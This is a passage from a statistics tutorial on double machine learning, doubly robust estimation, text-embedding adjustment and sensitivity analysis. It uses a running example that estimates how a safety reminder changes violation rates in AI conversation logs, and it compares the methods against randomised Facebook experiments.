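With propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, both kinds of conversation get the same weight. But suppose the reminder appears in 95% of risky conversations and 20% of the others, and lowers violations by 6 points in the first group and 2 in the second. The average effect is −4 points. The weights are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the risky conversations, which the reminder was designed for, get less than a quarter of the total weight, and partialling out gives −2.9 points even with perfect predictions.

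The doubly robust score, also called the augmented inverse propensity weighted score, estimates the average effect itself. Write ℓ(1, X) and ℓ(0, X) for the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment. The estimate is the average over conversations of

ℓ(1, X) − ℓ(0, X) + D (Y − ℓ(1, X)) / e(X) − (1 − D) (Y − ℓ(0, X)) / (1 − e(X)).

The first two terms compare predictions. The other two use the observed outcomes to correct the predictions, giving extra weight to conversations whose treatment was unlikely.

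In the original example, suppose shrinkage moves each predicted violation rate a fifth of the way towards the average for its treatment group. With the reminder, the predictions are 10.6% and 2.6% instead of 11% and 1%. Without it, they are 13.4% and 5.4% instead of 15% and 5%. Comparing predictions alone gives an estimated effect of −2.8 points. With the correct propensities, the two corrections add −0.6 points each, which brings the estimate to −4. If shrinkage also moves the propensities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.74 and 0.26, the estimate is −3.6. As with partialling out, the remaining bias is a product of two errors, and it disappears if either the predicted violation rates or the propensities are right.

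Ahrens and colleagues tested this score on simulated data based on the 401(k) study, with a true average effect of 6,889 dollars. All methods used random forests with the same settings.

| Method | Cross-fitting | Average bias, dollars | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome predictions only | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Outcome predictions only | No | 644 | 81.5% |
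| Propensity weights only | Yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Propensity weights only | No | 747 | 85.3% |

Orthogonality made most of the difference, and cross-fitting helped little in the methods that weren't orthogonal. The last four rows look better than they should, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which an analyst with one dataset wouldn't know. Weighting by the propensities that the system logged, as described earlier, avoids the problem in the last two rows because those propensities don't have to be estimated.

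The doubly robust score's target makes its estimate less precise than the partialling-out estimate. In the example with 95% and 20%, its standard error for 10,000 conversations would be about 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for partialling out, because its estimate for a large group depends on the 5% of risky conversations that lack the reminder. An analyst who reports only the partialling-out estimate should say which conversations it mostly describes.

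### Partialling out or double selection

Double selection ends with an OLS regression, so by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem it is also partialling out, with the combined list of controls in both equations. In both methods, the bias depends on the product of the errors in the outcome and treatment models, so both fail if the two models miss the same confounders. In the client-version example, if the lassos drop all the old versions, the estimate stays at −2.0 with either method.

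Double selection has an advantage when a few strong linear relationships matter, because refitting by OLS removes the shrinkage. In the earlier example with 100 weak confounders, the outcome lasso drops them all and the treatment lasso shrinks their coefficients from 0.02 to 0.0115. Double selection refits and returns −4. Partialling out with the shrunken predictions gives

(−0.04 × 0.21 + 100 × 0.0022 × 0.0085) / (0.21 + 100 × 0.0085²) = −0.030,

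or −3.0 points, which is off by more than five standard errors. Refitting each lasso by OLS before computing the residuals would fix this, and a smaller penalty would reduce it. Double selection also produces a list of controls that a reviewer can read, and the result doesn't depend on a random split.

Partialling out is better when no short linear list of controls is adequate. It can use trees for thresholds and interactions, or ridge for many small coefficients. If ridge left X unpenalized and halved the coefficients on the client versions in both equations, only about a quarter of the 2-point bias they cause would remain.

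Cross-fitting also relaxes the sparsity requirement. Chernozhukov and colleagues report that, in a related model with instruments, the number of relevant terms s must satisfy s² ≪ n without sample splitting, but only s ≪ n with it. They also report that sparsity-based estimators of the partially linear model benefit similarly. Ignoring logarithms, the product of two lasso errors is small enough if the number of terms in the outcome equation times the number in the treatment equation is far below n. Suppose violations depend on 1,000 terms, but the code that adds the reminder uses only five. In a log of 100,000 conversations, the product of 5,000 is far below n, whereas 1,000 squared is a million, which is above n.

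For a modest table of controls, an analyst can easily run both. A large gap between them would suggest curvature, interactions or leftover shrinkage.

### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analyst can get similar protection by changing what the prior shrinks. Hahn and colleagues rewrite the two linear equations as

D = Xγ + V,

Y = θ(D − Xγ) + Xα + ζ, where α = β + θγ.

This is the same model as before, and without a prior it gives the OLS estimate, but independent shrinkage priors now apply to γ and α instead of to β. For the reminder, α is 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.038, the slope of Y on X from the start of this section. Shrinking α adds little bias to the estimate of θ because θ now multiplies D − Xγ, which is unrelated to X. The ridge formula for the bias now uses the slopes from regressing each control on the treatment residual instead of on the treatment, and these new slopes are close to zero.

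The analyst still has to estimate γ, so the protection depends on how good the treatment equation is. But the data determine γ more accurately when confounding is stronger, so the new model improves where the old one was worst. In the simulation where ordinary shrinkage had 35% coverage, the new model had 95.9%. Its average bias was 0.002, and its intervals were slightly shorter than those of OLS.

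A simpler remedy is to add the estimated propensity score as an extra control. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* shows that in a linear regression this removes the ridge bias entirely if the new column's coefficient is not penalized. The propensity score contains everything in the controls that predicts the treatment linearly, so once it is in the regression, shrinking the other controls' coefficients can't bias the estimate of θ. In the example with 99 useless controls, the estimate would return from −2.3 to about −4. Dropping a confounder from the propensity model would still bias the estimate, but shrinking that model uniformly would not, because the unpenalized coefficient on the new column rises to compensate.

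Adding the propensity score to tree-based models reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The same paper simulated a non-linear outcome with five controls and a constant true effect of 3, and ran BART, the tree method described earlier, with and without the propensity score. The Bayesian causal forest also includes the propensity score, but it models the treatment effect with a separate set of trees, using a prior that favours similar effects for everyone.

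| Method | Error, n = 250 | Coverage, n = 250 | Error, n = 500 | Coverage, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84 | 42.5% | 0.31 | 79% |
| BART with propensity score | 0.54 | 78% | 0.24 | 91% |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.26 | 94.5% | 0.20 | 94.5% |

The causal forest's prior was correct in this simulation because the effect was constant. When the effect varied, the forest's intervals covered the average effect 93% of the time with 250 observations and 91% with 500. In a simulation with a linear outcome, a varying effect and 250 observations, coverage was 84%, compared with 90% for BART with the propensity score. An analyst who uses either model for a safety measure should therefore compare its interval with one from the cross-fitted doubly robust score, which doesn't depend on a prior for the treatment effect.

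## Adjusting for prompt text and choosing the prediction models

In the invented example, a single control X records whether a conversation is risky. A real log usually contains the conversation itself, and the analyst has to infer the risk from the text, as with query difficulty in the routing example from Frauen and colleagues. To adjust for text, the analyst must first turn it into numbers. This step can lose the confounder or keep so much detail that the treatment becomes almost perfectly predictable.

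If the code decides whether to add the reminder using only a classifier's score and chance, the analyst needs to control only for that score, not for the prompt text. If the log omits the score, the developer can rerun the same version of the classifier on the stored text. The analyst needs to adjust for the text itself when a user or human reviewer read it before deciding whether to add the reminder, or when the score wasn't logged and the original classifier no longer exists.

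### Scores, topics and embeddings

A substitute classifier gives one readable number, but its errors leave some confounding. Suppose a new classifier's label agrees with X in 90% of conversations and is wrong at random in the rest. A regression on the reminder and this label gives −1.2 points instead of −4. The label removes only about half of the 6-point bias because, among conversations with the same label, those with a reminder are still riskier on average.

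Topic labels are coarser. A topic model works from word counts, so a novelist's question about poison and a poisoner's may look the same.

An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text. It keeps much more information about the text, but no single number has a fixed meaning. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, point out that a network's later layers can undo any rotation of these numbers, so nothing in training causes the confounder to be captured by a single number. Approximate sparsity is therefore hard to justify, even if only one feature of the text matters.

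Suppose the risk X lies along one direction of a 768-number embedding. If one coordinate lined up with that direction, its coefficient would be 0.05 and the other 767 would be zero. A random rotation spreads the 0.05 over all 768 coordinates, so a typical coefficient is 0.05 / √768 = 0.0018. With 10,000 conversations, the typical t-value is below 1 in the outcome equation and below 3 in the treatment equation. The lasso cut-off is about 5.8, so double selection drops almost all the coordinates and returns the raw estimate of +2. The rotation doesn't affect OLS, which still gives −4.

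Schulte and colleagues found the same pattern with 50,000 film reviews. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether a review was positive, and adjusted for 768-number embeddings from the language model BERT. DML was strongly biased with lasso and with random forests, whose trees split on one coordinate at a time. It was unbiased with unpenalised linear models, although they ran only five simulations. When they simulated more complicated confounding in chest X-rays, DML with a neural network was the only method with valid intervals.

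Another option is to train the embedding for the task. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) does this by keeping only information that predicts the treatment or the outcome, along with what the model needs to understand language. *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency* (2025) instead asks a language model to guess the treatment and the outcome, and uses the guesses as extra predictors. In data on online jewellery auctions, this gave a more precise estimate than embeddings alone, but greater precision doesn't show that the bias was smaller.

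### When the text predicts the treatment too well

Keeping more of the text can eliminate overlap. Suppose the system adds the reminder whenever a message contains a phrase from a fixed list. Such phrases appear in 80% of risky conversations and 20% of the others, and among equally risky conversations they are unrelated to violations. Controlling for X alone gives an estimate of −4 points with a standard error of 0.66. A model given the whole text can learn the list. If its propensity scores reach 0.98 and 0.02, the standard error rises to about 1.9 points, and if it predicts the reminder perfectly, no variation in the reminder remains from which to estimate the effect.

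The analyst could leave the phrases out only by assuming that they don't matter once X is known. That assumption is doubtful because someone wrote the list of phrases to catch dangerous requests.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) considers treatments that are properties of the text, so the full text always determines the treatment. One solution is to estimate a controlled effect by modelling the outcome from the text and treatment together, without a propensity score. But an outcome model alone does not protect the estimate from regularisation bias.

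Overlap can also seem worse than it is. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder, with good overlap, and gave the analyst only a large set of noisy text-like features. As they added features, more of the estimated propensity scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. Features that only reflect the confounder can't make the true probabilities more extreme, so these extreme estimates must be wrong.

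A calibration check on held-out conversations can help distinguish a real loss of overlap from an overconfident model. If 98% of the conversations with a predicted probability near 0.98 did get the reminder, the loss of overlap is real for that set of controls. If only 80% did, the model is overconfident and needs a stronger penalty or recalibration. Zhang and Cai warn that dropping the extreme cases discards valid data without solving the problem. They instead select a small set of words and check that the treatment residuals are unrelated to the outcome residuals. This check can reveal that a set of words is inadequate, but passing it doesn't prove the set is adequate.

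*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) compares several text representations, using real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes. One uses a sparse autoencoder to convert each embedding into 128 features, at most 32 of which are active for any text. The true effect was 2, and the table shows the average bias of the DML estimates.

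| Texts and confounder | No adjustment | Topic model | Embedding | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, about computers or not | 0.153 | 0.066 | 0.187 | 0.048 |
| Newsgroup posts, three topics | 0.157 | 0.080 | 0.191 | 0.054 |
| EU laws, five overlapping labels | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.291 | 0.132 |

Adjusting for the raw embedding gave worse estimates than not adjusting at all. This was probably because Zhong and colleagues used simple prediction models without much tuning, a ridge-type logistic regression for the treatment and a linear regression for the outcome. The embedding itself must have contained the necessary information, because the sparse features come from it and adjusting for them worked much better. Even with the sparse features, none of the DML intervals contained the true effect, because they were far too narrow for the remaining bias.

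Matching on the sparse features had 91% to 95% coverage in these three settings. It compared only texts with nearly identical features, so it used less than half a percent of the treated texts. That did no harm here because the effect was the same for every text. If a reminder worked better in some conversations than in others, the estimate would describe only a tiny and possibly unusual group of them.

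People can read sparse features, which is an advantage. When posts about religion were part of the confounding, the features that best predicted treatment included explicit Bible references. A developer who found no risk-related features among the best predictors of treatment would have reason to distrust the estimate.

### Twelve learners for one effect

After choosing a representation, the analyst has to choose the models, often called learners, that predict the outcome and the treatment. Ahrens and colleagues show how much this choice can matter by reanalysing Arindrajit Dube and colleagues' 2020 study of Amazon's MTurk, where employers post small online tasks. The outcome is the logarithm of the time a task takes to fill, and the treatment is the logarithm of the payment. If higher pay barely speeds up hiring, employers have considerable power to set wages. The task's title, description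 and keywords are confounders because harder tasks may pay more and also take longer to fill.

The data cover 258,352 tasks. Ahrens and colleagues kept the original hand-made controls, such as the allotted time and title length, and added embeddings from the language model DeBERTa. They fine-tuned it separately for the outcome and the treatment within each round of cross-fitting. They used three folds, kept each recruiter's tasks in the same fold and took the median over five random splits. R² is the share of variance that a learner predicts in held-out data.

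| Learner | R², outcome | R², treatment | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 6% | 28% | 0.75 | 2.39 |
| Lasso | 15% | 33% | −0.01 | 1.35 |
| Ridge | 6% | 28% | 0.64 | 3.02 |
| Random forests (3 versions) | 12% | 48% | −0.19 to −0.18 | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Boosted trees (3 versions) | 85% to 86% | 74% to 75% | −0.06 to −0.04 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Neural networks (3 versions) | 1% to 4% | 3% to 22% | −3.93 to 2.08 | 1.87 to 3.23 |

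The estimated effect of a 10% higher payment ranges from cutting the time to fill a task by about 31% to lengthening it by 22%. With boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another, the reduction is about half a percent. Most of the extreme estimates have large standard errors, which is a reason to distrust them. The random forest estimates are harder to recognize as unreliable because they look moderately precise, even though they are more than three times as large as those from boosted trees. Only the random forests' poor fit for the outcome shows that something is wrong.

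Boosted trees clearly predicted best, so Ahrens and colleagues could have stopped there. They also tried stacking, which averages the learners' predictions using weights that are at least zero and sum to one. For the outcome, stacking picks the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (Yᵢ − w₁ℓ̂₁(Xᵢ) − … − w₁₂ℓ̂₁₂(Xᵢ))²,

where ℓ̂₁ to ℓ̂₁₂ are the learners' held-out predictions. A second set of weights does the same for the treatment. Boosted trees got about 99% of the weight for the outcome and 98% for the treatment, and the stacked estimate was −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020. Using the single best learner for each equation gave −0.060. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely almost entirely on the same three learners.

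A third approach tests whether each learner could be the best of the twelve and averages those that pass. It gave −0.059. Based on average p-values, only two versions of boosted trees passed the chosen threshold of 0.2. A threshold of 0.1, which is also common, would have admitted a neural network with an outcome R² of 1%. A poor learner can pass when its errors are so erratic that the test lacks the power to reject it.

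The strong results for boosted trees may not contradict the argument about rotated embeddings, because Ahrens and colleagues fine-tuned their embeddings to predict the outcome and the treatment, and also had hand-made controls, which suit trees well. Schulte and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding and didn't test boosting. An analyst therefore can't choose a learner from either result alone.

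### Tuning, and whether better prediction means less bias

Learners also have settings, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty. Bach, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning*, tested how to choose them on 1,600 simulated datasets from 16 designs, each with 1,000 or 2,000 observations and 200 controls. They compared lasso, random forests, boosted trees and an automated system that searches over many models, and tuned each in three ways:

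- on the full sample, before cross-fitting with the chosen settings,
- on half the sample, estimating the effect on the other half,
- separately within the training data for each fold.

Tuning on the full sample and tuning within folds performed about equally well. Splitting the sample in half was worse because it left less data for estimation, though in a further simulation this disadvantage faded as the sample grew. Tuning within folds keeps the held-out data fully separate, as the DML algorithm requires, but takes several times as much computing. Full-sample tuning seems a reasonable shortcut when there are only a few settings to tune. Fine-tuning an embedding on the full sample would be much riskier, because a language model has enough parameters to memorise individual outcomes.

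Better predictions generally came with better effect estimates. Bach and colleagues combined the prediction errors for the outcome and the treatment into one measure, and large biases were less likely when this combined error was lower. Choosing the learner with the lowest combined error gave the lowest average error in the effect estimate. But the relationship was noisy, especially in small samples, so the best predictions didn't always give the best estimate. Stacking did well in typical cases but had a high average error, because random forests performed badly in several designs.

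The reminder example shows how fit can mislead. Suppose X again lies along one direction of a 768-number embedding, and the analyst uses partialling out with ten folds on 10,000 conversations. The approximate results are:

| Controls and learner | R², outcome | R², treatment | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label that is right 90% of the time | 1.3% | 23% | −1.2 |
| Embedding, lasso with the formula penalty | 0% | 0% | +2.0 |
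| Embedding, ridge tuned for prediction | 0.4% | 31% | −3.0 |
| Embedding, OLS | −7% | 30% | −4.0 |

OLS is the only unbiased method in the table, even though its negative R² means that it predicts the outcome worse than the average would. Its errors from fitting noise cancel between the two equations, as they do without cross-fitting. OLS does well here because the true relationships are linear and there are 13 conversations for every number in the embedding. Ridge predicts better in both equations but leaves some of X in both sets of residuals. Using the best-fitting model for each equation, the label for the outcome and ridge for the treatment, gives −3.4.

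A low R² doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad either. Violations are rare and mostly due to chance, so even perfect knowledge of X would explain only 2% of their variance, compared with 36% of the variance in reminders. Since no single R² threshold suits every log, the analyst should compare learners with one another and with a plain average.

*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Fuhr, Berens and Papies, 2024) recommends boosted trees as the default, based on simulations of many settings. Lasso was biased when the confounding was non-linear, unless the analyst added suitable transformations of the controls by hand. The simulations mostly used ordinary numerical controls and continuous treatments, so the recommendation may not carry over to embeddings. The paper also reviews 36 published applications, 27 of which used only one learner, so their readers cannot see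 whether different learners would disagree, as they did on the MTurk data.

### Prompt optimisation with DML

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply DML with embeddings to language-model data in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*. They want to find the best prompt for each query without running the model on every candidate prompt. They treat the prompt as the treatment, the answer's score as the outcome and the query as the confounder, because some queries are easier than others.

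They convert queries and prompts into 768-number embeddings and compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. For mathematics problems, they keep 40 numbers per query and 15 per prompt. Boosted trees predict the score and the prompt's numbers from the query. A type of random forest then uses the residuals to estimate how each prompt's effect varies between queries.

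The prediction step falls short of the standards above. Chen and colleagues used one type of learner with fixed settings (usually 100 trees with a depth of 3), and the main results don't report how well it fit or include estimates from any other learner. Principal components could also drop a confounder, because they keep the largest differences between queries, which may have little to do with difficulty.

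These weaknesses matter less than they would in a real log, because the data contain almost no confounding. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues ran 201 prompts on 185 queries and got 37,185 results, one for every combination. The other two datasets also contain every combination. Because every prompt was run on the same queries, a perfect model of the treatment would predict the same average prompt for every query. Subtracting the predicted score still makes prompts easier to compare by removing differences in query difficulty, but this reduces noise, not confounding.

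Their method ranked prompts better than an ordinary prediction model, though the rank correlations were low for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, it scored 0.061 against 0.044 for mathematics, 0.128 against 0.098 for charts and 0.151 against 0.135 for data analysis. In the final mathematics test, its prompts produced correct answers to 270 of 300 problems, compared with 268 for the best competing method.

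Chen and colleagues found that performance on charts fell when they kept more numbers per query, and they attribute this to poor overlap. Overfitting seems more likely, because queries can't predict prompts in a complete grid. They could test the method better by deleting results from the grid so that elaborate prompts appear mostly with hard queries, then checking whether DML recovers the effects in the full data.

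*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) weights observational data on prompt edits using the state of the prompt before each edit, and describes the results as adjusted associations, not causal effects. The optimiser's earlier steps may still confound these associations, and one edit often changes several features at once.

### A procedure for text controls

For a log in which the text is the main confounder, the analyst could proceed as follows:

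1. **Cut the text off before the reminder**, and add the scores and settings that the code used, if the log has them.
2. **Build at least two representations**, such as a set of readable labels and an embedding. Fit anything that learns from the outcome or the treatment inside the cross-fitting folds.
3. **Run several learners for both equations.** A sensible set is a plain average, OLS or logistic regression, ridge, boosted trees and a small neural network. Tune the last three, and give every learner the same folds.
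4. **Report the held-out fit of each learner for each equation.** A learner that does well on violations but poorly on reminders may still leave confounding behind.
5. **Plot the propensity scores** from each treatment model, separately for conversations with and without the reminder, and check their calibration. If extreme scores are well calibrated, the analyst can restrict the question to conversations that could have gone either way, and should say how many that leaves.
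6. **Show every estimate with its standard error**, including those from learners that fitted badly. Choose the rule for the main estimate, such as stacking, before seeing any of the effects. If learners with similar fit give reminder effects of −4 and −1 points, report that range as well, because the standard error of the main estimate doesn't include it.

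## Testing log-based estimates against randomised experiments

Double selection and partialling out reduce the bias from shrinking or dropping logged controls, but they can't remove confounding by variables the log never recorded. We learn little from simulations about how much this matters in practice, because the researcher decides what the simulated log leaves out. A better test is to run a randomised experiment, estimate the same effect from the platform's logs as if the experiment had never happened, and compare the two estimates. Researchers have done this on a very large scale at Facebook, for adverts and for links shared by friends, and the log-based estimates came close to the experimental ones only for the links.

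### Advertising experiments

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments with 1,673 outcomes. Facebook had randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advert, or a control group, which couldn't. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the advert. To imitate a company that hadn't run an experiment, the researchers set the control group aside and compared users in the test group who saw the advert with those who didn't.

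They adjusted this comparison with DML, using neural networks and over 5,000 variables per user, including age, recent activity, interests, past responses to the advertiser, and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond. The table shows median lifts, where lift is the percentage by which the advert raised the response rate of the people who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | DML | Propensity score matching | Median gap, DML and experiment |
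|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

DML estimates differed significantly from the experimental estimates for about 75% of outcomes. They were usually more accurate than the raw comparison, but less accurate for roughly a fifth of outcomes. DML removed at least 80% of the bias for only 20% to 42% of outcomes, depending on the type of outcome.

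Gordon and colleagues believe this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". A user sees an advert only if they open Facebook, the advert wins an auction for a space on their screen, and they scroll far enough. The auction uses competing advertisers' bids and predictions that Facebook keeps updating. For most user variables, the researchers had only the values from the Sunday before the campaign, and they had the predicted response rate only from the first auction. The median campaign ran for 30 days, and platforms don't usually keep the details of every auction.

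This diagnosis is plausible, but the study didn't test it by adding the missing auction data. Gordon and colleagues do cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had detailed bidding data and recovered an experimental result. Their own study used the same neural network settings for every experiment, so better tuning might have helped somewhat, although more accurate outcome models didn't consistently give more accurate effect estimates.

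Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. Gordon and colleagues suspect that this kind of targeting adds confounding. A reminder aimed at risky conversations is targeted similarly.

### Links shared by friends

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it too. Facebook had randomly hidden some of these posts and recorded which ones. People shared a link 0.130% of the time after seeing a friend's post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook had hidden the post, so seeing the post made people 6.8 times as likely to share the link.

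The researchers then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user hadn't seen a friend share the link. They estimated propensity scores by ridge regression and compared exposed and unexposed cases with similar scores.

| Controls | Estimated ratio | Share of the naive bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | – |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 28% |
| All basic user variables | 20.0 | 39% |
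| Basic variables and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 78% |
| Basic variables and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 91% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 97% |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 | |

Without controls, the estimate was 320% too high. Controlling for how often the user had previously shared links from the same website reduced this bias more than controlling for thousands of other behaviours. With all the controls, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

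Shrinkage probably contributed little to the remaining error, because the method used only the ranking of the propensity scores and penalties from 0.1 to 50 gave similar results. The study therefore mainly tests which controls matter, rather than testing DML.

The success of the adjustment depended on having informative data about users' past sharing. For the 20% of websites that were least popular before the study, every adjusted estimate was about as biased as the naive one. Few users had ever shared anything from those sites, so the most useful control was nearly always zero.

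The size of the bias also depends on how the effect is expressed. As a difference in sharing rates, the naive estimate was 0.126 percentage points and the experimental one 0.111, an error of only 13%. The error was small because sharing was so rare without exposure that the difference couldn't have exceeded 0.130 points. The error for the reminder could be much larger, because 13% of the conversations that received it would have ended in a violation without it.

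### Why the answers differ

The main reason is probably how well the log measured what determined exposure. People see links that their friends share, and friends tend to have similar interests. A user's past sharing from a website measures their interest in it quite directly. For adverts, exposure depended on a changing auction that the stored data described only in part, even with 5,000 variables.

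The size of the effect matters too. Even with all the controls, the estimated rate of sharing without exposure was about 9% too low. This error hardly matters when exposure raises the rate almost sevenfold. But if an advert's true lift is 5%, underestimating the rate without the advert by the same proportion makes the lift look like 15%. The advertising estimates were often much further off than this, so small effects explain only part of the difference.

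### What this suggests for safety interventions

Both studies measured what people did, not how a language model behaved, so applying these results to safety measures is an inference. It seems reasonable to infer that unlogged causes of treatment can bias an estimate whatever the outcome is. But the size of the bias may differ, because a model's reply depends largely on the conversation, which the log usually contains, while a purchase depends on much that Facebook doesn't record.

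If code adds the reminder and the log records every input the code uses, the developer is better placed than either research team, because unconfoundedness follows from how the system works.

If the developer knows the trigger but didn't keep its inputs, the problem resembles the advertising one. The system might recalculate a risk score after every message and store only the latest value, or stop adding reminders when traffic is heavy. A general description of the user and topic may be a poor substitute for the score the system used.

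If a human reviewer or the user made the decision, the trigger is unknown. The link study suggests looking for a closely related past behaviour, such as the same user's earlier attempts at the same kind of violation, before adding thousands of general variables. This won't work for new accounts or new kinds of misuse, which have no history. Even a 9% underestimate of the reminder's 13% counterfactual violation rate would reduce the estimated benefit from 4 points to just under 3.

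### How strong would an unlogged confounder have to be?

Without an experiment, an analyst can still calculate how much unlogged confounding it would take to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the omitted-variable formula for this purpose:

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × (σ_Y / σ_D).

- R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that the unlogged confounder explains, after adjusting for the logged controls.
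- R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains, after adjusting for the controls and the treatment.
- σ_Y and σ_D are the standard deviations of that remaining variation.

For the reminder, σ_Y is 0.27 and σ_D is 0.40. A confounder that explains 5.8% of both gives

√(0.058 × 0.058 / 0.942) × 0.27 / 0.40 = 0.040,

which is enough to erase the 4-point effect. Cinelli and Hazlett call this 5.8% the robustness value. A reviewer can calculate it from a published regression table. Divide the t-value by the square root of the degrees of freedom to get f, and then

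robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

The reminder's t-value is about 6 and the square root of the degrees of freedom is about 100, so f is 0.06. To find the strength needed to make the 95% interval include zero, the analyst first subtracts 1.96 / 100 from f, which gives a strength of about 4%. The analyst can also choose another threshold. For example, if the reminder is worth keeping only when it prevents at least one violation per 100 conversations, the bias must reach 3 points to change the decision, and the strength needed is 4.4%.

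Collecting more data doesn't make the estimate more robust to confounding. With a million conversations, the t-value would be about 60, but f would still be 0.06 and the robustness value 5.8%.

A confounder below the robustness value of 5.8% in both equations cannot erase the effect, but one well above it in one equation and below it in the other might. X, for example, explains 36% of the variation in reminders but, after adjusting for the reminder, only 2.2% of the variation in violations. Omitting it still causes a bias of 6 points.

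The unlogged account flag from the earlier example shows the same imbalance, explaining 14% of the remaining variation in reminders but about 0.1% of that in violations. The formula gives a bias of 0.9 points, which matches the estimate of −3.1.

The same bound covers several confounders acting together, including non-linear ones, if the two shares describe their combined strength. *sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett) provides software for R and Stata and shows how to bootstrap by resampling whole groups, such as all of a user's conversations.

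### Benchmarks from logged controls

It is hard to say in the abstract whether an unlogged confounder could explain 5.8% of anything. Comparing it with a logged control makes the question easier. Suppose an unlogged variable is unrelated to X and has half of X's estimated coefficient in each equation, 0.15 for the reminder and 0.025 for violations. It could shift the estimate by

0.025 × 0.15 / 0.16 = 0.023,

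or 2.3 points, so the reminder would still prevent at least 1.7 violations per 100 conversations. Erasing the effect would take about two thirds of X's coefficients. A developer who knows that the risk classifier drives most reminders might reasonably rule that out. If a human reviewer adds them, the same claim would be much harder to defend.

Cinelli and Hazlett warn against copying a logged control's R² values directly into the formula. A variable with half of X's treatment coefficient explains 9% of the total variation in reminders, a quarter of X's share. But X explains 36%, so the variable explains 14% of what is left, and this larger number belongs in the formula. The outcome side also needs a correction, because adjusting for the treatment creates a correlation between X and the unlogged variable. According to Cinelli and colleagues, using the uncorrected values can seriously understate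 the possible bias.

Cinelli and Hazlett's main example estimates how being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur affected people's attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. Women were at particular risk, so they used gender as the benchmark. A confounder three times as strong as gender would have left 32% of the estimated effect, although the remainder might not have been statistically significant. This is reassuring only if one accepts that no unrecorded factor had a much stronger influence than gender on who was injured.

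### Sensitivity bounds with machine learning

Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the method in *Long Story Short* to estimates that use machine learning. For partialling out, their bound is

|bias| ≤ |ρ| × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × (σ_Y / σ_D),

where the R² values can now include non-linear relationships. ρ is the correlation between the errors that the missing confounder causes in the outcome and treatment models. Setting it to 1 gives the worst case. The analyst estimates the σ terms by DML and can add sampling error to the bounds, which requires the prediction errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), as before.

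Bias from missing confounders scales with σ_Y / σ_D. Controls that predict the outcome reduce σ_Y and leave less room for bias, but controls that predict the treatment reduce σ_D, which magnifies the bias. If reminders appeared in 95% of risky conversations and 5% of the others, σ_D would fall from 0.40 to 0.22 and the robustness value from 5.8% to 3.2%. An embedding that predicts the reminder very well can therefore make the estimate more fragile, unless it also captures the missing confounders.

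For the average effect from the doubly robust score, the treatment term depends instead on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the treatment given the controls. The account flag doubles the average precision, from 6.3 to 12.7, because it moves some reminder probabilities to 0.95 or 0.05. The worst-case bias is then 2.4 points, although the actual bias is still 0.9. An analyst can lower ρ to narrow these bounds, but needs to justify the lower value.

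Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to the data on 401(k) savings plans described earlier. After adjustment, eligibility appeared to raise households' net financial assets by $9,002. Like logs, these data lack relevant information. They don't describe the employer, and some employers add their own contributions. The researchers assumed that missing employer characteristics explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility.

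In the worst case, this would cause a bias of $4,196, but the lower confidence limit was still positive, at $2,497. A confounder as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. The worst case was probably too pessimistic, because none of the observed controls had a ρ above one half. But these are judgements about employers, and no experiment was available to check them.

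### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome, is something the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounders can. The analyst runs the same adjustment with this outcome in place of the real one, and an estimate clearly different from zero is a warning that confounding may remain. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that political scientists and economists use the term "placebo test", though not always with the same meaning.

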